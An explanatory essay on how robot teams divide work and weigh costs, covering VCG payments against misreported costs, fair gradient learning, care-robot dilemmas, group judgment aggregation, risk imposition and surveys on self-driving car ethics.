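Robots with one owner can divide their work by an auction in which no money changes hands. In Koenig and colleagues' auctions, a robot can bid the extra distance it would travel if it took the task. This bid is the robot's difference reward with the sign reversed, if G is minus the team's total distance and the default is not taking the task. The lowest bid therefore comes from the robot that would add the least to the team's total distance. Each robot sends only one number per task, not its map and plans. The owner, who writes the bidding program, has no reason to make the robots bid falsely because the owner wants the total distance to be low.

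When robots have different owners, they may not report their costs honestly. Suppose three robots are waiting for a lift that takes one robot at a time, and each trip lasts a minute. Every minute of waiting costs the pharmacy robot's owner 6, the cleaning robot's owner 3 and the laundry robot's owner 1. The order with the lowest total waiting cost is pharmacy, cleaning, laundry, at 5. But if the lift's program accepts whatever the robots report, the cleaning robot can claim a cost of 10 a minute and go first. Its owner saves 3, while the total rises to 8.

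The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, removes the advantage of lying. It chooses the plan that is best according to the reports, then charges each participant for the cost that its presence imposes on the others:

| Robot | Own waiting cost | Waiting cost of the other two | Their cost if this robot were absent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
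| Cleaning | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Laundry | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A cleaning robot that reports honestly costs its owner 4 in waiting and payment combined. If it claims 10 and goes first, the others' waiting cost is 8, so it must pay 7 and its owner is worse off. Understating doesn't help either. If the pharmacy robot claims only 2 a minute to reduce its payment, it goes second, pays 1 and waits at a true cost of 6, for a total of 7 instead of 4.

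The payment works for the same reason as the difference reward. An owner's waiting cost plus payment equals everyone's total cost minus a number that the owner's report can't change. The owner therefore wants the total to be as low as possible, and an honest report lets the program find the plan that achieves this. The main difference is that VCG replans for the other robots when calculating what would have happened without the owner's robot.

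Somebody also has to receive the money, here a total of 5. Hao and colleagues list budget balance, meaning that the payments add up to zero, as a common requirement for such schemes. Handing the money back to the robots that paid it could give them a new reason to lie. *SPARCAS* (2019), a scheme for robots that meet at intersections, gives the money collected at one intersection to robots elsewhere at the time. The robots at each intersection calculate the order and the payments themselves, so they need no central computer, but the result is efficient only for that intersection.

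### Finding paths for robots that may lie

Delivery drones that share a city's airspace pose a much larger version of the lift problem. In *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider agents that each report how much they value reaching their destination and how much each step costs them. A planner then assigns paths that don't collide. Finding the best set of paths can take exponentially longer as the number of agents grows, so planners usually use faster methods that may not find it.

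Those shortcuts can give agents a reason to lie again. If the reported costs influence which plans the program examines, an agent can use a false report to steer the search towards a plan that suits it. Friedrich and colleagues prevent this by fixing the candidate plans before the program uses any report, so lying cannot change the list. In their fastest method, the program draws random priority orders, usually 100, and makes one plan from each, in which every agent avoids those ranked above it. It then picks the candidate with the highest total reported welfare and charges VCG-style payments. The best plan may not be among the candidates.

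In tests on standard maps, the exact method produced the highest welfare but could not solve the larger problems within the time limit of 60 or 90 minutes. The random-order method solved them in time and did better than first come, first served, which Friedrich and colleagues say is the rule the European Union uses for drone airspace. The size of the improvement depends on the values and costs the researchers assumed, and they note that more varied ones would increase it. In one test with 1,810 agents, most payments were zero or very small. The researchers also assume that agents don't lie about their starting points or destinations.

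*Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) proposes another mechanism under which an agent does best by reporting its cost per step truthfully and never loses by taking part. Computation is still a serious obstacle for robots whose physical movements need detailed planning. *Paying for Space* (2026) applies VCG payments to collision avoidance, and the central calculation took 147 seconds in a landing problem with only three agents. The researchers also had one randomly chosen agent misreport its costs by a factor of 100. The payments helped make honesty the better choice, but the method can't guarantee that honesty is always better because it only approximates the exact calculation.

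### Weighing a drone's battery against its mission

Bids and reported costs are only as good as the numbers behind them, and a robot on a low battery has to express very different things in one number. Smyrnakis and Veres illustrate this with a drone that can either land at once, which is cheap and safe, or pick up a parcel first, which takes more effort and may make the later landing unsafe. If it lands now, the whole team's mission fails. A simple version of the drone's objective is to minimise

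w_m × control cost + w_e × mission cost,

where w_m and w_e are weights that the designer chooses. Say that landing has a control cost of 1 and fetching the parcel has one of 6, while a failed mission costs 10. With both weights at 1, landing costs 11 and fetching costs 6, so the drone fetches the parcel. If w_m is 3, landing costs 13 and fetching costs 18. The drone lands with its battery safe, and the team fails.

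Smyrnakis and Veres recommend making w_m much smaller than w_e, or setting the cost of failure well above the highest possible control cost. This protects the mission, but it can also make a robot accept too high a control cost. If w_m is 0.01, the drone would fetch the parcel even at a control cost of 900, because 0.01 × 900 is 9, less than the 10 for a failed mission. If the control cost is also the designer's only measure of a dangerous landing, a tiny weight removes both danger and energy use from the decision. It would be safer to require enough charge for a landing as a constraint, like the hospital's 15% floor.

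### Learning from two scores at once

The weights in these examples stay fixed, but a learning program can adjust the balance between the individual and the group as it learns. Many such programs use a gradient, the direction in which to change a neural network's settings to raise a score fastest. An agent with an individual score and a collective score has two gradients, and they conflict if following the gradient for one score would lower the other score.

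Yang Li and colleagues proposed altruistic gradient adjustment (AgA) in 2024. According to Kim and Sycara's *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), AgA combines the two gradients with a correction that pulls agents towards stable points of the collective score and pushes them away from unstable ones. Kim and Sycara object that AgA requires extra computation and does not ensure that agents share rewards fairly.

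The paper's own method, FCGrad, checks at every step whether the two gradients conflict. If they don't, it takes a weighted average of them. If they do, it follows the gradient for whichever score is lower, the agent's own or the group's average, after removing the part that would harm the other score. For example, let the individual gradient be (2, 0) and the collective gradient (−1, 1). They conflict because 2 × (−1) + 0 × 1 is negative. If the agent is doing worse than average, FCGrad changes the agent's settings in the direction (1, 1), which for a small step raises the agent's score and leaves the collective score unchanged. If the agent is doing better than average, the direction is (0, 1), which raises the collective score and leaves the agent's unchanged.

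Kim and Sycara tested the methods in three simulated games. In Cleanup, four agents score by collecting apples, which stop growing unless somebody clears away waste. When the agents learned from the collective reward alone, one of them took most of the apples while another mainly cleaned. With FCGrad, the average score was comparable, and the four agents earned similar amounts. The table gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all the agents earn the same:

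| Learning signal | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective reward only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Individual reward only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Individual reward with a penalty for inequality | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

A low coefficient does not always mean good performance. In Harvest, agents trained with the inequality penalty had the lowest coefficient but performed poorly. In the Coins game, equality reduces the agents' total reward. An agent earns 1 for any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its colour, and 15 out of 16 coins are green. Each time the green agent lets the red one take a green coin, the pair earns −1 instead of 1.

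Kim and Sycara prove that all the agents' scores converge to the same value under FCGrad, but their proof requires conflicts to keep occurring, which they accept may not happen in practice. Each step also protects only the agent's own score and the average, so it can still lower another agent's score. The results come from four runs per method in small games, not from robots.

*COSAC* (2026) is closer to the difference reward and estimates each agent's contribution to a shared result. The researchers tested it on teams of language models answering multiple-choice questions. The reward combined the share of agents that were right with a measure of how well the team agreed on the right answer. COSAC outperformed the comparison methods at all three weightings tested, and its lead was largest when only agreement on the right answer counted. That is plausible, since it is hardest to tell what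 any one agent contributed when the reward is for agreement, but the test used only ten questions.

### What the designer has to supply

All these methods require a G and work equally well whether it is good or bad. In Agogino and Tumer's rover problem, G counts only the closest observation of each rock, so rovers get no reward for a second view. The researchers mention that scientists who wanted three-dimensional images might value pictures from two rovers. If G reflected that preference, the same formula for D would reward a second rover for visiting the rock instead of for going elsewhere.

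The choice of G also determines who is left worse off, and who is entitled to make that choice is a question of authority, not engineering. In the lift queue, G is the sum of the owners' reported waiting costs, so the laundry robot goes last every time these three robots meet, and an owner with more money to spend can report a higher cost for the same wait. Like Open-RMF's cost formula, this sum leaves out visitors waiting for the same lift.

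## Whether meeting the set objective makes an action morally right

A designer who has found a good way to make robots serve G may feel that this settles the moral question too. A robot is a tool, after all, and it seems odd to ask more of a tool than that it do its job. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. A tool acts rightly when it serves its function.
2. The tool's designer or owner sets its function.
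3. So the designer or owner defines what is right for the tool to do.

This is the argument from design. (It has nothing to do with the argument for God's existence that goes by the same name.)

Engineers sometimes work as if meeting the set objective made an action right. Badea (2022), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, presents a program that picks the "ethically preferred" action, and counts the program as correct if it makes "the decision which we want it to". One test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. The user sorts the values at stake into layers, and a value in a higher layer outweighs any number of values in lower ones. If the user ranks Hal's life above Carla's, the program recommends taking the insulin. If the user puts both lives in the top layer, they cancel out, Carla's property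 rights decide the matter, and the program recommends leaving it. The program meets its objective both times, even though the recommendations conflict, so meeting the objective can't be all that makes an action right.

### Good tools and bad ends

The first premise has some support. The philosopher Geach, in *Good and Evil*, argues that "good" works differently from "red". If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. You couldn't learn separately that it is good and that it is a car, and then conclude that it is a good car, because nothing is simply good. What makes a car, a knife or a stomach good depends on the kind of thing it is. Someone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for doesn't know what a good one would be. But once we know the kind, Geach thinks, whether something is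 a good example of it is a matter of fact, not taste. On this view, we can say whether a machine is a good delivery robot and whether it has just made a good delivery.

For the same reason, an action that meets its set objective is not necessarily morally right. A chess move is a human act, but a good chess move is not necessarily a good human act, and calling a man a good burglar does not commend him. (Geach deliberately ignores any distinction between good and right, but "right" behaves similarly here, since the right move in a chess game can be the wrong thing to do.) Suppose a pharmacist programs a hospital robot to carry stolen morphine to the car park every night. The robot arrives on time, hits nobody and never lets its charge fall below 15%. These are good deliveries and they meet the objective the pharmacist set, but they are part of a theft.

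Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, makes the related point that a nuclear missile can be excellent of its kind and still evil. He means this as an objection to Geach, because it suggests that we can call something bad without meaning that it is a bad example of some kind of thing. Geach could reply that the bad thing is the human act of firing the missile. On either view, the missile's quality as a missile does not settle the moral question.

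Pigden's definition of a good X also helps show where the argument from design goes wrong. A good X does, to a high or satisfactory degree, what Xs are "supposed, or required" to do, and the requirement can come from convention, somebody's self-interest or morality. The first premise is plausible when the requirements are the designer's, but the conclusion is interesting only if they are moral. If "right" means "as the designer requires" throughout, the argument proves only that designers decide what they want their robots to do.

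A defender could limit the first premise to tools with a morally acceptable function. That would exclude the morphine run, but somebody would then have to judge the function by a standard the pharmacist didn't set. The limit also wouldn't be enough. Delivering samples and staying charged are both acceptable functions for a hospital robot, yet the rule that sends it to recharge at 25%, well above the 15% floor, can still take it away from a sample that a bleeding patient needs.

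Another defence is that a robot can't do wrong at all. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviews two accounts that support this view. James Moor distinguishes machines designed to be safe, such as an autopilot, machines that reason with ethical premises, and full ethical agents, which can also justify their judgments. Only humans currently count as full agents. Kenneth Himma's definition requires a moral agent to make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules. By these standards, the pharmacist does wrong but the morphine robot doesn't. That seems correct, but it doesn't rescue the argument from design, because nobody thinks the pharmacist's instructions make the pharmacist's own conduct right. It does suggest that "what the robot ought to do" is best read as shorthand for what people ought to have it do.

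### More than one principal

The second premise assumes that a robot has one function and that one person, or one agreed group of people, sets it. *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical monitoring system that detects risky behaviour by a patient. The patient tells the system that he doesn't want it to invade his privacy, and the system must decide whether to warn his physician. The physician's purpose in using the system favours a warning and the patient's favours silence, though "monitoring the patient" describes both purposes equally well.

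Their scheduling assistant has a similar problem. It negotiates meetings with other people's assistants, and its user can't make a certain time. The user is happy for one colleague to know why, but not the other. The assistant is supposed to protect its user's privacy and also help all three agree on a time. In a third example, a failing drone must crash either on an outpost where its operator's relatives are or on a small village, and the operator can overrule the drone's choice. If the person in control defined what was right, crashing on the village would be right if the operator ordered it, however many people lived there.

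Belloni and colleagues conclude that there is no right way to manage such conflicts, though the system can delay, hand the decision to someone else, give up a goal or look for more information. Their conclusion is too general, because in some conflicts one principal plainly has the better case. For example, the operator's fondness for relatives is a poor reason to kill a larger number of strangers. But that judgment requires comparing reasons, and the drone's function doesn't determine how they compare.

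The defender might add a rule that the owner's purpose always takes priority. A contract or law may well let the owner decide, but who should decide when people disagree is a separate question. The rule would give every robot a single function, but it would also make it right for the monitoring system not to report that a patient is in danger if its owner had bought it only to cut costs.

### One life now or several later

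In the cases so far, the designer's objective may be bad. A harder test is an objective that most people would approve of, such as saving as many lives as possible. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) imagine a care robot that serves up to three patients in separate rooms. The robot uses one unit of energy for each unit of distance, and once it starts charging, it can't stop until the battery is full. The patients' requests range from fetching water to resuscitation. At each decision, the robot can either answer a request or recharge.

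A designer can make this robot prioritize people over its battery by setting the reward for a rescue higher than the penalty for running flat. Baum and colleagues then describe a case where either choice puts lives at risk. The robot is in a room with a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough charge to resuscitate the patient but not to reach the charger afterwards, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later.

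Suppose that nobody else can help, that resuscitation works nine times in ten, and that there is an 80% chance that two more patients will need it while a stranded robot would still be flat. If the robot stays, it saves 0.9 lives on average. If it recharges in time for the others, it saves

0.8 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.44.

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would therefore have a reason to send the robot to the charger. Raising the reward for saving a life wouldn't change this, because the higher reward would apply to the later patients as well. If each life were worth 1,000 points, sending the robot to the charger would still score higher, 1,440 to 900.

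On a duty-based view, the robot should stay, because this patient needs help now and the robot can give it, while the other two may never need any. The duty to rescue doesn't require the robot to maximize the number of rescues over the night. The view can still take numbers into account. If two patients had already collapsed next door, many people who believe in such duties would let the robot go to them instead.

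Baum and colleagues think that at least some ethicists would want the robot to stay. They also claim that, whatever utilities the designer assigns, one can construct a case in which the robot ought not to maximise them. This is convincing if the utilities depend only on who survives. In the example, counting later patients at half weight would keep the robot in the room, since 0.72 is less than 0.9, but with four later patients the figure would return to 1.44 and the robot would leave. A designer could instead impose a penalty worth 100 lives for walking away from a patient the robot could save. In a hospital with three patients, that would always keep it there. The penalty works as a rule against leaving, expressed as a number, because it depends on what the robot does and not on how many people live. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*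 (2025) makes a more cautious claim, that rewards for outcomes tend to fit a consequentialist account of ethics.

Baum and colleagues worry mainly about trust. If people saw the robot turn round and leave a dying patient, they would stop trusting it, so even an ethicist who thought that leaving was right might not want to build such a robot. But lost trust is also a consequence. If distrust made staff call the robot less often, and more than 0.54 lives were lost as a result, the expected-value calculation would also favour staying. Baum and colleagues accept that a full moral agent would take trust into account, and that for a consequentialist, adjusting the robot's utilities might then be enough. They answer that today's machines are not such agents, that common sense is not consequentialist, and that people want firm guarantees in advance. The two views differ most clearly when nobody will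 ever learn what the robot did, because no trust can be lost and the consequentialist's robot goes to the charger, while the other robot stays.

A guarantee also protects patients from bad forecasts. If the true chance of two later emergencies is 30% rather than the forecast 80%, recharging saves only 0.54 lives on average, and the robot has left someone to die because of an error in its data.

To provide guarantees, Baum and colleagues propose a "deontic filter", which removes forbidden options before the robot compares expected utilities. Like the 15% floor, the filter is a constraint, but it protects the patient. If a request is high priority, the robot must answer it. If the request is low priority and answering it would leave the robot unable to reach the charger, the robot must recharge. Otherwise, both options are allowed, and the robot picks the one with the higher expected utility.

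The filter, however, works only if the robot knows what a request is for. In this hospital it doesn't, because the designers have hidden the priorities from it so that patients won't mark every request for a glass of water as urgent. For uncertain cases, Baum and colleagues weigh each principle by its importance and by the probability that it applies. This brings back numbers and can let many minor reasons outweigh a major one. They also mention a precautionary version, in which a tiny chance of an emergency is enough, but a robot that followed it strictly could never recharge while a call was waiting. The guarantee is therefore firm only when the robot knows the facts, as it does once it is in the room with the patient.

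*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes adding a similar filter to a robot that learns from rewards. The robot would gradually learn from a "moral judge's" feedback which reasons should restrict its choices. This makes the filter more flexible, but somebody still has to choose the judge.

### Right for the robot, wrong for the system

Suppose staying is better by the care robot's own standard, but going is better by the fleet's standard, the number of lives saved overnight. A manager might report that staying is right for the robot and wrong for the system. If the manager means only that staying scores well on one measure and badly on the other, the two claims are consistent, just as a big flea can be a small animal. If both are moral claims about the same act, whether they contradict each other depends on what makes a moral claim true.

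Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or has programmed. To them, the manager's report is a real contradiction. Staying with this patient in these circumstances can't be both morally right and morally wrong, so one of the standards gives the wrong answer, and neither has authority because it is in the software. A realist can accept that people in different positions have different duties. Perhaps a nurse at the bedside should stay and a manager should send the equipment where it will save the most lives. Those duties conflict, but a realist can consistently believe in both because they concern two different people's actions.

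Relativists think that an action is right or wrong only relative to some moral standard, such as the code of a particular society. Both halves of the report can then be true, because each may rely on a different unstated standard. The argument from design is strongest on this view, since the designer's choice can be right by the designer's standard. But the same choice can be wrong by the nurse's standard, and a relativist designer has no way to show that the nurse is mistaken. A relativist may also doubt that a fleet's scoring formula is a moral standard, since nobody lives by it.

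Contractualists ask which principles people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only the patients' complaints count here, since robots and fleets have none. The patient in the room loses a 90% chance of survival if the robot leaves, while each of the two possible later patients loses a 72% chance if it stays. Compared one at a time, the patient in the room has the strongest complaint, which favours staying. But if the three patients had chosen a policy the day before, when each was equally likely to be the first to collapse, leaving would have given each of them better odds. Contractualists disagree about which comparison to make. Whichever set of principles they settle on, however, it can't both permit and forbid the same act, so the manager's report is a contradiction for them too.

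Pigden, an error theorist, would reject both halves. Pigden thinks that people who make moral judgments are attributing a kind of property that doesn't exist, so most of those judgments are false, though morality may be a fiction worth keeping.

### Whether a system has a standpoint of its own

In the care robot's case, "the system's standard" is a measure that somebody wrote. The phrase would mean more if a group could hold views of its own, a possibility that Christian List and Philip Pettit defend for some human groups. According to List's summary in *Group agency and social ontology*, they hold that social scientists often need to attribute beliefs and intentions to groups as well as to individuals, although group agency still depends on individuals.

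Their case starts from a puzzle about voting, which works just as well with robots. Three robots have to push a hospital bed along a corridor together. They should go only if the path is clear and the weakest battery among them has enough charge for the trip. Each robot makes its own estimate of both:

| | Path clear? | Charge sufficient? | Go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Yes | No | No |
| Robot B | No | Yes | No |
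| Robot C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority judgments are inconsistent even though each robot's own judgments are consistent, because most robots accept that the path is clear, most accept that the charge is sufficient, and most reject the conclusion that follows from these two premises.

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes the same pattern for three judges who must decide whether a defendant caused an injury, whether he owed the victim a duty of care, and so whether he is liable. The court finds him not liable if it votes on the conclusion, but liable if it votes on each premise and derives the conclusion from those votes. With three premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose the robots also need a free lift, and each robot doubts a different one of the three conditions. All three robots would vote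 to stay, but a majority would accept each condition, so a fleet that voted on the premises would set off.

List and Pettit proved that this is not a quirk of majority voting. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out the theorem. No voting rule can do all of the following when the questions are logically connected in this way:

- accept any consistent set of judgments from the members
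- always give complete and consistent group judgments
- count every member equally
- decide each question only by the votes on that question, and in the same way for all questions

A fleet could require a larger majority, but with three connected questions it would need more than two-thirds, which for three robots means all of them. No column in the table is unanimous, so the fleet would not reach any judgment. List and Pettit prefer to give up the last condition, for example by letting the votes on the premises decide the conclusion.

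Pettit argues that groups with a lasting purpose are under great pressure to do something like this. A political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence will look ridiculous if it simply takes a fresh vote on other spending in September. A group that keeps its judgments consistent over time, even against its members' views, behaves like a subject with a mind, and Pettit sees no good reason to deny that it is one.

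The obvious reply is that the robots need a rule for combining their estimates, but this doesn't make the fleet a new moral subject. List and Pettit stress that two groups whose members hold identical views can reach different conclusions under different procedures, but the votes and the procedure fully explain this. If two fleets have the same readings and only one of them sets off, it is because their programmers installed different rules.

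Moen also rejects group agents, but does so because members can vote strategically. Suppose robot A's owner wants the bed to stay where it is. A can report that the path is blocked even though it has judged it clear. Two of the three robots then report a blocked path, so the fleet stays put even if it votes on the premises. Moen concludes that members' preferences control what the group "believes", whatever its official procedure. This problem is serious for robots with different owners, but much less so for a fleet whose single owner has programmed every robot to report honestly.

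Pettit answers an objection that is stronger against the single owner's fleet than against human groups. Some philosophers deny that behaving like a subject is enough to be one if the behaviour comes from "remote control or advance rigging". Pettit replies that human groups form their judgments internally. In the fleet, engineers have determined how each robot judges the path and how the program counts the votes. A court's constitution also fixes its procedure in advance, so such rigging is a matter of degree. But judges can notice that their votes conflict, argue about it and change the procedure, which the three robots can do only if somebody has programmed them to.

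Philosophers still disagree about the nature of human groups. Rovane (2014) accepts group agents but finds List and Pettit's combination of real group agency with individualism unstable, and Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist. The outcome has limited bearing on robots, because even if a fleet were an agent, its judgments could be morally wrong, as a company's can.

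The choice of rule, on the other hand, has practical effects. Suppose that each robot is right about each condition 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. The table shows how often the fleet would set off when both conditions hold, and when the charge is sufficient but something is blocking the path:

| Rule | Sets off when it should | Sets off when the path is blocked |
|---|---|---|
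| Majority vote on each premise | 80% | 9.3% |
| Majority vote on the conclusion | 70% | 6.9% |
| All three robots must vote to go | 26% | 0.4% |

Voting on the premises, the method Pettit expects most groups to adopt, moves the bed most reliably but is also the most likely to push it into an obstacle. A hospital might accept that risk if the obstacle is usually a laundry cart, but require unanimity if it is often a person. The hospital can't make this choice from the robots' votes alone, because they contain no information about how much a delay would harm the patient or how badly the bed could hurt someone in the corridor.

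## Whether a robot should decide for its user or for everyone affected

A patient waiting for an operation and the hospital's manager may want the robots to follow different rules, even if they agree on how bad a delay or a collision would be. This is because the patient needs the robots to move only one bed, while the manager has to choose a rule for every bed they will move that year.

A robot that can't be morally responsible for its decisions acts as a proxy for people who can, but it is often unclear which people. The philosopher Thoma (2022) calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* and distinguishes two groups the robot might represent. Low-level agents are the robot's user or the kind of person whose decisions it has taken over, such as a driver. High-level agents are people such as designers and regulators, who can decide how thousands of robots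 behave.

Thoma separates this question from who should be responsible for any harm. A designer could try to build the car its users would want without letting them change anything. The car would then decide from the users' point of view, but the designer would still carry most of the responsibility.

Thoma argues that when the outcome is uncertain, the right choice can depend on whether we consider one robot or many, even if the robots never affect one another. On this view, swerving could be right for one car considered alone but wrong as a policy for a thousand cars in the same situation.

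### One delivery and ten thousand

Suppose a robot with a low battery can accept a delivery or decline it. If it accepts, it gains 10 points with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it runs flat on the way, which costs 60. The average result is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3,

so a robot that maximises its expected score accepts.

An owner with one robot and one delivery to make might still refuse. If the points are money, losing 60 may hurt this owner more than six times as much as gaining 10 helps. The owner should refuse if the loss feels more than one and a half times as bad as its face value, as it might for someone who can't afford a repair. Economists can account for this in ordinary expected utility theory by giving each extra unit of money less value than the last.

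But some people would refuse even if the points already measured everything they cared about. Thoma calls this "pure" risk aversion, and mentions the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory as one that allows it. For a gamble with two outcomes, Buchak's formula is

value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. With r(p) = p, the delivery is worth −60 + 0.9 × 70 = 3, as before. With r(p) = p², it is worth −60 + 0.81 × 70 = −3.3, and the owner declines. Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent leaves no room for the second owner, because it tells the agent to maximise the expected value of its performance measure. Thoma's complaint is that designers adopt this definition without noticing that it settles how much risk a robot will take with other people's lives.

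Now consider a company whose robots will make 10,000 such trips. The standard deviation of one trip, a measure of how far the result typically falls from the average, is

√(0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 60² − 3²) = √441 = 21.

If the trips are independent, the expected gain is 30,000, and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of trips, to 21 × 100 = 2,100. The company would lose points only if its total fell more than 14 standard deviations below the expected gain, which will never happen in practice. It should accept every trip, including the one that the cautious owner would have refused.

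In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send its team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer who has to choose one policy for 100 independent cases can expect to save 150 people with the risky policy and 100 with the safe one. The risky policy also has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one, so the safe policy looks hard to defend here.

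Another of Thoma's examples is less convincing. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Thoma thinks that many drivers would stay, to rule out killing two people. Yet Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² still favours changing lanes, because the formula roughly doubles the weight of both small risks. A driver who stays is probably treating two deaths as more than three times as bad as one, but the example was meant to exclude this by counting all lives equally.

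### When failures come together

Thoma acknowledges that the argument assumes independent outcomes. But robots in one fleet often share software, maps, a phone network and a power supply, so a single fault can stop many of them. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stalled robotaxis in much this way.

Suppose that the company's 10,000 trips all take place on one night. On one night in a hundred, a shared fault makes every trip fail. On the other nights, each trip fails independently with probability 1/11. The overall chance that a given trip fails is 0.01 + 0.99/11, which is still exactly 0.1, so the single owner faces the same gamble as before. The company does not:

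| How trips fail | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30,000 | 2,100 | Practically none |
| With a shared fault one night in 100 | 30,000 | 63,000 | 1% |
| Always all together | 30,000 | 210,000 | 10% |

In the second row, an ordinary night earns about 36,000 and the bad night loses 600,000. In the last row, the company is in the same position as the cautious owner, with every number multiplied by 10,000, and adding more robots no longer makes the result safer.

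A company that could survive the bad night might still accept every trip, since its good and bad nights would average out over many years. A company that would go bankrupt should limit how many robots take such trips at once. The limit might also protect other people, because 10,000 robots that stop on the same night may do more than 10,000 times the harm of one if they block the roads or corridors that repair crews need. Taking the risk is therefore not always best from the high-level point of view, and a regulator who assumes that robots stop independently of each other may be less careful than the owner of a single robot.

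### What people want from self-driving cars

The question of whom to protect is starkest for self-driving cars, because the user may die. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, reports six online surveys about cars that must kill either their passengers or pedestrians. The surveys recruited participants in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The table shows one result from each survey, on a scale from 0 to 100.

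| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save only one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that protects you and a relative, or one that would sacrifice you both? | Median 50 for the protective car, 19 for the other |
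| 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying it |
| 376 | Should the law make a car sacrifice itself to save ten people? | Average agreement probably between 33 and 46 |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a car with and without such a law? | Median 21 with it, 59 without |

Participants approved of cars that minimise deaths and were glad for others to have them, but many preferred a car that would protect them and their own families. They also expected manufacturers to give minimising deaths a lower priority than they thought it should have.

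Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could increase them. In an invented example, human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in a region, self-driving cars would kill 100, and the law would save five of those 100. If the law put people off self-driving cars and delayed the switch by a year, 900 more people would die, and the law would take 180 years to save that many. But this assumes that people would act as they said they would in the survey, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinions on such a new subject may change. The survey also asked about buying cars, whereas someone who hails a robotaxi doesn't choose its program and may never ask about it.

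Later work suggests that people may be less selfish than the surveys indicate. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that in the third survey, people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimises deaths, and that most cars carry only one person. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes experiments in which Frank and colleagues asked people to judge a crash as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those who judged as passengers were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most still chose to sacrifice the passenger.

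In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary on the original surveys, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) object that some scenarios showed participants only the passenger's side. Car buyers are sometimes pedestrians too, and may forget that other people's cars endanger them if those cars put passengers first. They suggest asking people to imagine both positions, but report no data of their own. The objection applies less strongly to the fourth survey, which did ask about other people's cars.

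On the other hand, a 2023 online study by Joo and Kim again found a gap between what people approve of and what they want for themselves, according to the review *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025). Participants rated cars that minimise total harm as more ethical and better for society, but their individual preferences did not match those ratings.

*Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) found a smaller gap among 460 people in China. About 56% would design a car that sacrifices the few to save the many, and 44% would buy one. An "egoist" car that always protects its owner would attract 42% as buyers. A "hybrid" car was by far the most popular, and 77% would buy one. It protects its owner when the owner is in danger and saves the larger group when only pedestrians are in danger.

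The hybrid's popularity is puzzling because it does the same as the egoist car when the choice is between the owner and five pedestrians. The participants may have liked its behaviour in the other cases, or its description. They also saw the four programs in a fixed order, with the hybrid last. A manufacturer could take the result as support for a car that kills five people to save its owner, though the same participants mostly rejected the egoist car, which would do the same.

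### Small risks instead of certain deaths

Real cars constantly make small choices about risk, such as driving closer to one vehicle than another, but they rarely face a certain death on either side. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied these small choices with a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. The middle position minimised the chance of a collision. Moving the car closer to one road user raised the chance of hitting that one, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

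On average, participants moved the self-driving car away from the car with more people in it. When the passengers on either side changed from one and one to five and one, the chosen position shifted by nearly nine steps if the self-driving car was empty. It shifted by between six and seven steps if participants imagined themselves inside, and the difference between the two shifts was too small to distinguish from chance. They accepted a higher risk of dying themselves to make a worse collision less likely. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest for the passenger, so the original participants probably hadn't misunderstood the risk.

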